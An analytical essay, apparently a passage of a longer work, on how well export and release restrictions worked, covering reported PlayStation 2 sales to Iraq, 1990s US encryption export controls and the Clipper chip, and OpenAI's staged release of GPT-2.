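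Sony's point about the shortage is less convincing than it sounds. Sony planned to ship three million consoles to the United States by the end of 2001, so 4,000 was a tiny share. NCSA's *Playing the Supercomputer Game* reports bids of up to $1,000 on eBay. Even at that price, 4,000 consoles would have cost $4 million, which a government could afford.

The claim is weakest on why Iraq would choose consoles over PCs. Majak said that some desktop PCs were rated at 6,500 MTOPS, the unit the US used to set its limits on computer speed. That seems high for a PC with one processor, given the ratings of Pentium IIIs at the time, but even a much slower PC would have been easier to program and connect than a console. Farah's sources did not explain what calculation a drone required that a single PC could not do. The US Energy Department estimated in 1998 that even a simple nuclear weapon required no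 more computing power than a PC could provide.

Farah replied to this objection that the sanctions covered PCs and not toys, and Huffman agreed that consoles would pass customs more easily. This is the best argument for taking the story seriously, and it would have been strong if PCs had been scarce in Iraq. The only direct testimony came from Out-Law's anonymous source, who said PCs were not scarce there.

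Even a working cluster might not have done much harm. John Carey, a defence consultant, told Huffman that Iraq's old Soviet-era missiles were too inaccurate to be a threat, however sophisticated its computers. Faster trajectory calculations on the ground would not have made the missiles accurate enough.

Tighter export controls would probably not have helped either. The reported buyers shopped in the United States, where Japan had already allowed Sony to sell millions of consoles. The American limit for exports to Iraq was only 6 MTOPS, and Majak said the console almost certainly exceeded it. If so, the law already forbade the shipments, and the gap was in customs inspection.

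### Console clusters and commercial chips in weapons

NCSA's cluster cost a little more than $50,000. Its builders hoped it would perform half a trillion operations a second, but at the speed measured for matrix multiplication, the 65 consoles it used for computing would have reached about an eighth of that. NCSA's director, Dan Reed, told Markoff that the economics of games consoles would "drive the next big wave in high-performance computing".

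The PlayStation 3 was due in November 2006 with a fast network port, a hard drive and much more memory than the PlayStation 2. insideHPC's *Do video game consoles make good cluster nodes?* (2006) still described it as unlikely to work adequately in a cluster, because it was hard to program, could not use the fastest kinds of network and would come without technical support from Sony.

The US Air Force proved this too pessimistic within two years. In May 2008 it bought 336 PlayStation 3s, put them on metal bread racks and installed Linux. Two consoles cost about $600 together, while a server with two comparable processors cost up to $8,000 and was only about a third more powerful, according to *Why Does the Air Force Want Thousands of PlayStations?* (2009). The consoles gave about ten times as much computing power for the money. In 2010 the Air Force built the Condor Cluster from 1,760 of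 them, making it the 33rd fastest computer in the world at the time, according to We Are The Mighty. Scientists also used PlayStation 3 clusters to process drone footage and study black holes, according to OSnews, though newer hardware overtook them within a few years. *The PlayStation Supercomputer* (Moss, 2018) traces the chip from the PlayStation 3 to the world's fastest supercomputer.

Farah's sources were therefore right that a military could build a useful supercomputer from games consoles, but wrong, or at least several years early, about the PlayStation 2. The Air Force succeeded with a later console designed with networking in mind, and its specialists could buy whatever else they needed. Its success is not evidence either way on whether Iraq bought any consoles.

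The war in Ukraine is more relevant to the Japanese ministry's worry, which was about parts inside a weapon. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, ordinary commercial electronics have turned up in missiles and drones, and Japanese officials have acknowledged that Japanese-made components and machine tools contributed to the production of conventional weapons. A guidance system may need only a cheap, reliable chip, which could be far below any limit on computing speed. These finds support the ministry's view that civilian parts can matter in weapons, but they do not show that the PlayStation 2 was especially suitable. Its unusual speed, which drew all the attention in 2000, may not have mattered.

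Japan has since put more weight on who will use a product and for what. In April 2025 its cabinet approved rules requiring exporters to get permission to sell certain general-purpose goods if there is concern that the buyer will use them to develop conventional weapons, according to METI (2025), the Trade Ministry's successor. Exporters to trusted countries also need permission if the ministry warns them of such a risk, mainly to stop goods from being passed on elsewhere. Under rules like these, officials who suspected that an American wholesaler was buying consoles for Iraq could have intervened before the consoles left Japan, but they could not have stopped a group from buying them one at a time from toy shops in Detroit.

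## Whether a restriction can hold: encryption export rules

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. It was probably why Japan put the PlayStation 2's memory card under export control, and it caused a much longer dispute in the United States, where the government classed most encryption products as munitions until late 1996. The central issue in that dispute was controllability, which is whether a restriction can in practice keep a technology from the people it targets. A supercomputer has to pass through a port and needs somebody to maintain it, whereas anyone with an internet connection can copy an encryption program.

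### What the agencies feared

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, and in the 1990s much of what it intercepted was unencrypted. In *Statement for the Record*, NSA deputy director McNamara (1999) told Congress that encryption had long required cumbersome hardware, which few besides governments and armies used. McNamara said that once encryption became ordinary software, adversaries who had never used it would start to. Even if encryption only delayed the NSA, McNamara argued, it could do harm, because intelligence that arrives too late is worthless. McNamara's example was the Battle of Midway in 1942, which the US Navy won with help from codebreakers who had learned of Japan's plans.

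The NSA did not expect to hold encryption back forever. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would decline in the long run, and they wanted the controls to delay that decline. Licensing also showed them what American companies were building and gave them some influence over it.

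The FBI worried about criminals at home, whom export controls did not directly affect. In March 1995 its director, Louis Freeh, told a House committee that without a prompt solution criminals' telephone conversations "will become indecipherable by law enforcement" (quoted on a slide from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL). Two years later, in *Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997), he told senators that encryption had frustrated 12 of the bureau's court-approved interceptions in 1996, up from 5 in 1995. He also said that the number of computer cases involving encryption or password protection had risen from 20 to 140 over three years.

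Those numbers were small, and the second pair counted ordinary passwords as well as encryption. However, Freeh was mainly arguing about the future. He conceded that no policy would stop every criminal from finding strong encryption, but he feared a communications network with unbreakable encryption built in, which criminals could use without having to look for it. He proposed "key recovery", under which a trusted third party would keep a spare key for each product and hand it over when a court ordered it.

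### Forty bits

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. An attacker who knows the encryption method but not the key can try every key in turn until the message makes sense. This is called a brute-force search, and it on average succeeds after trying half the keys. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to let companies easily export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. They could sell stronger products at home. Banks could buy products of any strength, and American firms could usually get licences to equip their foreign subsidiaries. The same rule limited public keys, the large numbers that let two computers agree on a secret key without prior contact, to 512 bits. Public keys need to be much longer than secret keys because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts to break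 them.

The National Research Council committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Critics assumed that it marked what the NSA could break. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history sympathetic to those critics, quotes the journalist Steven Levy's description of export-grade encryption as strong enough to protect data from casual intruders "but not from the [g]overnment itself". On that view, the limit depended on the NSA being able to break encryption that others could not.

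A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977, used 56-bit keys. The table shows how long various machines would have taken to try every key, calculated from their reported performance. The figures come from the National Research Council, *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell* (1997), and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

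| Date | Equipment | All 40-bit keys | All 56-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 15 days | 2,700 years |
| January 1996 | One $83,000 graphics computer at MIT | 15 days | 2,750 years |
| Early 1997 | 250 workstations at Berkeley | 11 hours | 82 years |
| July 1998 | EFF's purpose-built machine | 12 seconds | 9 days |
| January 1999 | The same machine with nearly 100,000 PCs | 4 seconds | 3.4 days |

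The French search broke a message of the kind a customer might have sent to Netscape's online shop in "secure" mode. Damien Doligez, who ran the search, pointed out that many people had access to as much computing power. So within three years of the 1992 agreement, encryption that was supposedly kept weak enough for intelligence agencies to break could also be broken by any well-equipped university. The limit was still generally in force when the Republican congressman Tom DeLay (1997) complained in *Need for a New Policy on Encryption* that protection from 1992 could hardly still be reasonable.

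EFF built its machine in less than a year for under $250,000 by connecting an ordinary PC to a large array of custom chips. EFF put its speed at 88 billion keys a second, while Rambus' *DES Key Search*, an account of the machine's design, put it at 92 billion. The machine won a public contest in 56 hours, by chance finding the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken four and a half days. In January 1999, with help from volunteers' PCs, it found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF (1999).

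### What officials got wrong about brute force

Crowell, then the NSA's deputy director, told Congress in March 1997 that the Berkeley workstations would need 41 years on average to find a 56-bit key. A year later, Litt (1998) testified for the Justice Department that finding one such key had taken 14,000 PCs more than four months, and that the FBI obviously did not have such resources. The four-month figure was already out of date. Whitfield Diffie (1998), a co-inventor of public-key encryption, noted in the foreword to EFF's book about the machine that a second internet search had taken only 39 days, although it had to cover 85 per cent of the keys.

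Both officials had judged the difficulty of breaking encryption by how long it would take general-purpose computers. EFF's custom chips made its machine more than 3,000 times as fast as the Berkeley workstations, and the FBI could easily have afforded one. Cryptographers had discussed such machines since the 1970s.

Crowell and Litt were right about longer keys. Crowell estimated that the Berkeley workstations would need 13 trillion times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key. EFF's machine would cut that to about 4 billion times that age, still far too long to help investigators. Litt added that lengthening a key is far easier than speeding up a computer, and that 128-bit encryption was already becoming common.

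These sums also show why a fixed limit could not work for long. Suppose an agency can search a thousand times as fast as a good amateur. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so the agency can break keys about ten bits longer than the amateur can in the same time. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the amateur reaches the agency's present speed in 15 years. A limit set at the longest key the agency can break therefore keeps amateurs out for at most 15 years, and a lower limit keeps them out for less. The government could preserve the gap by raising the limit one bit every 18 months, but a thief who had recorded old messages could still wait until computers were fast enough to break them.

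### PGP, printed code and the courts

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email and files with keys far longer than the export limit. Users posted it only to American sites, according to Kehl and colleagues, but it soon reached people abroad. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years for possible export violations and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then a prosecution could have punished him and perhaps discouraged others, but it could not have retrieved the copies already abroad.

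The government also had to decide what counted as an export. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption code printed in it. The department replied that anyone could export the book, but exporting the same code on a floppy disk required a licence. A judge dismissed Karn's legal challenge in 1996. Zimmermann's allies used the distinction. MIT Press published the PGP source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

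The distinction between code on a disk and code in a book had some basis, though it looked absurd. Litt argued that the government was regulating what software makes a computer do, not the ideas a reader might take from it. Code on a disk is ready to use, while someone has to scan printed code and correct the errors. But once one person has done that, everyone else can download the result.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success than Karn. The government had told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999. The appeals judges wrote that secure encryption might help people "reclaim some portion of the privacy we have lost", in a passage that Bernstein quotes on the cr.yp.to blog. The court then withdrew its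 opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before the case could be reheard. Bernstein therefore never won a final judgment against the old rules, although popular accounts often say that the 1999 ruling ended them. The risk of losing may still have led the government to act sooner.

### Foreign products and the case for delay

Critics said that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. By March 1996 the security firm Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. But a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA that January found no foreign-made general-purpose software that included encryption. The two findings are compatible because a determined buyer could get a specialist program from abroad, while an office that wanted encryption inside its word processor or email still depended on American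 companies.

The National Research Council committee therefore agreed in part with each side. It concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, since American firms made over half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign firms had supplied the encryption that American firms could not export. But the major powers used their own ciphers, which American rules could not restrict. And few people used encryption even inside the United States, where it was legal at any strength, so some of the delay abroad would have happened anyway. Crowell, defending the government's policy, also said that tens of millions of software products contained encryption but hardly anyone used it.

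The committee thought that export controls can slow the spread of encryption products "but cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge", and that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run. Thirteen of its 16 members had seen classified material and reported that the secret details were not essential to the argument, so officials could no longer answer every critic by claiming to know something the public did not.

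### The Clipper chip

At home, the government tried to spread strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Under a system called key escrow, the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies so that neither could listen in alone. The agencies would release their halves when investigators had legal authority. During each call the chip transmitted a block of data that let investigators identify the chip and recover the key to the conversation.

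The scheme was voluntary, but the government planned to buy many of the devices, hoping the market would follow. Kehl and colleagues report that only two of 320 public comments were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to. Freeh's argument about built-in encryption was a partial answer, because unsophisticated criminals might use it without thinking.

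In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the mechanism. The receiving chip checked the block of data with only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed, after about 65,536 attempts. The two parties would then have Skipjack's full protection, and the government's keys would be useless. The attack was too slow to be convenient for ordinary calls, but it embarrassed a government that was asking the public to trust its design.

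Officials then moved the idea into software and offered better export terms to companies that adopted it. A 1995 proposal would have allowed exports of 64-bit products if an approved agent held the keys. In 1997 a group of cryptographers that included Blaze and Diffie objected that any such system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without spare keys, and that the store of keys would be worth attacking. *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow* (McCullagh, 1997) reported that Freeh went further in September 1997 and asked for a law requiring recoverable keys in all encryption products sold in the United States, "like an airbag in a car". The Clinton administration did not adopt the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Encryption Debate*.

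### How the controls came off

The National Research Council's 1996 report recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated", according to the text that Gilmore (1996) sent to a mailing list of privacy activists in *NRC Cryptography Report*. Tech Monitor's summary said the report wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and the government to raise that threshold from time to time as technology improved. Kenneth Dam, who chaired the committee behind the report, said in July 1997 that the remaining controls would give the authorities time to cope.

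The government followed some of this advice, but late. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. From the end of that year, a rule in the Federal Register (1996) let companies export 56-bit products for a transitional period while they developed key recovery. In September 1998 the government announced that it was dropping the key recovery condition for 56-bit products, two months after EFF had shown that a small charity could break them.

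In July 1999 McNamara was still warning that lifting the controls immediately would cause a loss of essential intelligence. That September the White House announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most buyers after a technical review, except in countries it listed as supporting terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The new rules took effect in January 2000. Some controls survived, and in 2001 the Department of Commerce still argued that they "can be very effective", because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

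Opponents of the export controls also made predictions. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The government removed most of the controls within two years, so nobody can check the forecast.

### Did the police lose their wiretaps?

Freeh did not say when criminals' calls would become indecipherable, but if he meant within about ten years, the warning was a false alarm. In February 2000 he reported only 53 cases from the previous year in which the FBI had failed to break encryption, according to The Register's *Crypto must be controlled* (2000). American courts also publish an annual count of wiretaps in criminal cases. The Mercatus Center (2016), a free-market research group, added up the counts for 2001 to 2014 and found that only 15 of 32,539 wiretaps had produced messages that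 investigators could not read, all of them in 2012 or later.

The later figures are very different. The table combines the Mercatus Center's total with numbers from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), JD Supra's *Warranted Wiretapping* and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Could not be read | Share unread |
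|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 | 15 | 0.05% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |
| 2024 | about 2,300 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The true share for 2025 may be nearer 35 per cent, because prosecutors submitted no data on 329 of the authorised wiretaps. So the harm Freeh described did affect a large minority of wiretaps, but a quarter of a century after his warning.

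Strong encryption had been free to download since 1991 and easy to export since 2000, but for more than a decade criminals under surveillance hardly used it. It became a bigger problem for investigators after companies began to turn it on for everyone. Apple and Google announced in 2014 that they would encrypt phones by default, and WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages in 2016. Freeh had been right to worry more about built-in encryption than about programs like PGP. Export controls were a poor remedy because they never restricted what Americans could buy at home. They indirectly weakened some products sold there, because some companies found it too expensive to make two versions and sold the weaker one everywhere.

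The FBI has long said that the wiretap counts understate the problem. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, argued in 2015 that agents do not seek a wiretap at all when they expect a suspect to use encryption, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). This is plausible, and the number of authorised wiretaps did fall by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2025. But at least some of the fall has other causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration obtained 741 fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2024, more than the whole national decrease between those two years, and explained that it had been clearing a backlog in 2024.

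Investigators can also solve a crime when they cannot read an intercepted message. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded 5,633 arrests from wiretaps in 2025, 3 per cent more than the year before, although there were fewer wiretaps. Investigators can learn who called whom, read the messages on a seized phone if they can unlock it, or persuade one member of a gang to talk. The courts do not record how many cases failed because none of these methods worked.

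The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said repeatedly that agents had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the year to September 2017. In May 2018 the bureau admitted that it had counted many phones more than once across three databases. The correct number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a lot of phones, and some must have belonged to murderers or their victims, but Wray had asked for new powers using a figure roughly four to eight times too high.

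Child-protection groups cite a fall in reports of suspected abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects these reports from American technology companies, received 20.5 million in 2024, down from 36.2 million in 2023. Much of the fall came from a new way of grouping duplicate reports, but the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, still about 7 million fewer than in 2023. Campaigners blame part of this on Meta, which began to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default in December 2023 and can no longer scan the content of those messages. The figures do not measure how much abuse went undetected, since one widely shared picture can produce thousands of reports. But encryption probably did reduce detection, a harm that the 1990s debate, which focused on wiretaps, largely missed.

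In Europe, police mostly point to how much they now depend on digital evidence. The European Commission said in June 2025 that about 85 per cent of criminal investigations rely on it. The figure indicates what the police could lose, but not how often encryption has stopped them.

The NSA's prediction is the hardest to assess, because the courts' reports leave out foreign intelligence and the agency's failures are secret. A 2010 British intelligence presentation, which Edward Snowden leaked and Bernstein quotes on the cr.yp.to blog, provides rare evidence. It described a decade of NSA work against internet encryption and said that "vast amounts" of data the agencies had previously discarded were "now exploitable". McNamara was therefore right that encryption would put a good deal of traffic out of reach, but the agencies recovered some of it by other means.

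### What the limits cost

The export rules weakened security long after they ended. In the late 1990s, 95 per cent of encrypted web connections were limited to 512-bit public keys, according to Bernstein. To stay compatible with old software, many web servers kept accepting such keys after 2000, and hardly anyone noticed.

In March 2015 researchers from Microsoft and the French institute INRIA, where Doligez had broken the Netscape message 20 years earlier, disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could change the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug in several major browsers made them accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key in a few hours for about $100 of rented computing. More than a quarter of encrypted websites were vulnerable at first.

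Two months later researchers published Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing keys. Many servers shared the same 512-bit number, so after about a week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each. Browser makers fixed both flaws quickly, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either on a large scale. But the people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whose encryption the export limits were never meant to weaken.

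The wider economic cost is less certain. Kehl and colleagues credit strong encryption with laying the groundwork for online banking, shopping and medical records. Bernstein, who fought the controls, doubts that weak encryption would have held commerce back. Amazon's revenue grew from $16 million in 1996 to $1.6 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force. On that evidence, the main harm was poorer security for a market that grew anyway.

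The strongest support for the 1997 warning about stores of keys came from a related system. A 1994 law required American telephone companies to build in wiretap access for police. In 2024 officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records, listened in on some people in politics and government, and copied information that investigators had requested under court orders. That December the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which even the company carrying the messages can't read and which another part of the government had tried to keep from becoming standard thirty years earlier.

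Governments made a similar mistake when they tried to control hacking tools. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added "intrusion software" to their dual-use list, after European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The definition covered programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how other programs run, which included much of what defenders use to test their own systems. The controls also covered the technical knowledge behind such programs. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, security companies objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign colleague about a flaw. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew, because of uncertainty about the rules, from a hacking contest in Japan that awards researchers prizes for finding flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. The department abandoned its draft, and in December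 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks.

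## From ability to misuse: the staged release of GPT-2

A government imposed the encryption rules on companies, but OpenAI chose to restrict its own language model, GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, announced the model but declined to publish the full version, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Its partners soon confirmed that GPT-2 could write passable fake news and extremist propaganda. Yet when OpenAI released the full model nine months later, it had found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions it had already released.

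### The announcement and the headlines

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text, using 40 gigabytes of writing from eight million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Given an opening sentence, it continued in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

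In its announcement, OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It gave no probability or date for any of them. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and published a much smaller model as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure usually means privately telling a manufacturer about a flaw so that it can fix the product before the public finds out. The comparison was loose because no software fix could protect people from convincing text.

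OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right, and it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

The next day The Independent ran Cockburn's (2019) report under the headline "AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators". The phrase "too dangerous" appears nowhere in OpenAI's announcement. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator?*, the story immediately became about the decision to withhold the model, and few outlets covered the research itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called such a headline "overwrought". Still, the journalists had not invented the idea, since a laboratory that withholds a model because of malicious uses does think that publishing it is too risky for the moment. But the headline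 left out OpenAI's uncertainty, and few readers would have guessed that the dangers included spam.

### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again within six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it changed its position in May and adopted staged release, which means publishing weaker versions of a system, or admitting few users, before releasing it widely. It also began to share the larger models privately with selected partners.

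| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

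(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

For the May decision, OpenAI weighed how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others would copy it, signs of misuse, and demand for good uses. It set no threshold for any of these, so outsiders could not tell what finding would have stopped the next release.

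One measurement did influence the release of the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions on a ten-point scale. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the scores as 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to publish. The reasoning is partly sound, because the relevant risk was whatever the full model added beyond the model already public. But a spammer would care more about how often the model produced a good sample than about how credible the good samples were, and in May OpenAI had said that the largest model produced good samples more often.

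### Fake news about a North Korean ship

The Cornell group's best-known experiment shows how a careful result can sound more alarming than it is. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and had it write 20 continuations. They used the 355-million-parameter version, the largest then public, and picked the three most convincing results. About 500 people then read the two genuine paragraphs, followed either by one of the three fakes or by the rest of the real article. *Not Your Father's Bots*, their Foreign Affairs article reprinted in Majalla, reports that 83 per cent of those who saw the real article found it credible. For the fakes, the figure ranged from 58 to 72 per cent.

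A newsletter item, *How to Share Dangerous AI*, summarised this research as confirming that GPT-2's output "can be as credible as New York Times articles", but the best fake scored 11 points below the Times. With about 125 readers per text, the margin of error on that gap is about ten points, so the Times was probably more credible, though by an uncertain amount.

The fake articles are strange to read. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, the academic version of the study, prints them in full in its appendix. One quotes North Korea's leader promising "comprehensive sports management restoration along the iron road", and another mentions "legitimate game-show celebrations". The appendix gives an invented congressional committee as an example of the obvious errors that the researchers filtered out, but the same committee appears in one of the three chosen stories. If most readers still found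 these articles credible, many of them were probably skimming. That makes the experiment weaker evidence of GPT-2's skill, but not necessarily of the danger, since people skim real news too.

A propagandist also wants to change readers' minds. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) ran three experiments for *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* and found that reading the generated text did little to change people's views on policy. Neither the *Foreign Affairs* article nor OpenAI's 2019 updates mentioned this result, although it bears more directly on propaganda than the credibility figures do.

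### Detectors and extremists

OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. In August, however, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, because most text is genuine. Suppose a website receives 100,000 articles, of which 1,000 are machine-written, and its detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time about both kinds. It will catch 950 of the machine-written articles but also flag 4,950 genuine ones, so only 16 per cent of the flagged articles will be machine-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would catch 999 machine-written articles and flag 99 genuine ones, so 91 per cent of the flagged articles would be machine-written.

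Forgers could also lower the detector's accuracy by fine-tuning GPT-2, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. To study extremism, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Their work was good evidence that extremists could use the model, but not that any wanted to. A movement has little reason to learn to fine-tune a language model if its supporters already write its propaganda for free.

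By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding also covered only the smaller models, because the largest had not yet been made public, so it does not show whether withholding the largest model prevented anything.

### Copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as GPT-2. That month, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling built and released a copy. The catch-up time, from a restricted ability first appearing to others having it without restriction, was therefore about six months. OpenAI's restriction probably achieved very little in the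 last three of its nine months.

The replications varied in quality, though. In *Addendum*, one replicator admitted mixing up training and test data and using measures "whose math I didn't understand". Several groups also withheld models they had built. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of their GROVER model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI's example may have encouraged this restraint and so slightly lengthened the delay.

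### Why the ability did so little harm

Kreps and McCain worried in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that GPT-2 could automate fake news "without requiring an army of human copywriters". But governments that wanted such an army could afford one. The St Petersburg troll farm that American prosecutors charged in 2018 had employed hundreds of people.

GPT-2 did not entirely replace the copywriter either. In the Cornell experiment, humans supplied the opening and rejected 17 of the 20 continuations. If each continuation was 400 words long, someone reading 200 words a minute would have needed 40 minutes to find three usable articles, or about 13 minutes per article. That is faster than writing them, but altering a few facts in a real news story can also be quick.

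Writing is also only part of the cost of propaganda. OpenAI said in its announcement that technologies like GPT-2 were reducing the cost of "generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns", as if these were much the same thing. Suppose a campaign spends a fifth of its budget on writing, and the rest on creating accounts, keeping the platforms from closing them and attracting followers. Free text would cut its costs by 20 per cent, and reinvesting the savings would let it grow by a quarter. If writing took four fifths of the budget, the campaign could grow to five times its size. The danger therefore depended heavily on writing's share of the budget, which the announcement did not discuss. That share was probably small for most campaigns, because getting people to read an article is harder than posting it.

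### Was it worth doing?

The best case for OpenAI's decision is that it was a trial run that did little harm. Researchers had a small model at once and the full one within nine months, and programmers built a code-completion tool and a popular demonstration website from the versions already public. The delay also led to experiments on credibility, detection and extremist use that probably would not have existed so soon. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued in OpenAI's defence that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

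Others thought OpenAI wanted attention. A critique in Zeus News mocked the "puffy press release" and its animation of dancing text. OpenAI did get publicity, but that does not establish its motive, and if it had wanted only publicity, it would not have needed to spend nine months on studies with outside universities.

The complaint about open research is better supported. Without the data and training code, other scientists could not check OpenAI's results. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for full publication. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, set out a case for release but declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model. Howard agreed with OpenAI that judging malicious uses takes people from several fields who know the relevant history. A specialist in propaganda or email fraud might have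 pointed out in February that propagandists and fraudsters already had enough text.

The partners' independence was also limited. Kreps and McCain received early access under a non-disclosure agreement, and their co-author Miles Brundage worked for OpenAI. The journal disclosed these ties, and the results were not especially flattering to OpenAI. But a partner who depends on a developer for access has a reason to soften criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access, so that auditors could criticize a developer without fear of losing access.

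It is harder to say whether the episode discredited later warnings. People still bring up GPT-2 when a company withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026, but nobody seems to have measured whether the comparison makes them less likely to believe the company. Developers did not abandon staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended it, but that it could fail if the model leaked. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the model itself, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days.

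### Jack Clark's second thoughts

Jack Clark co-wrote the February announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Five years on, in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) concluded that all the listed misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was the mass production of low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

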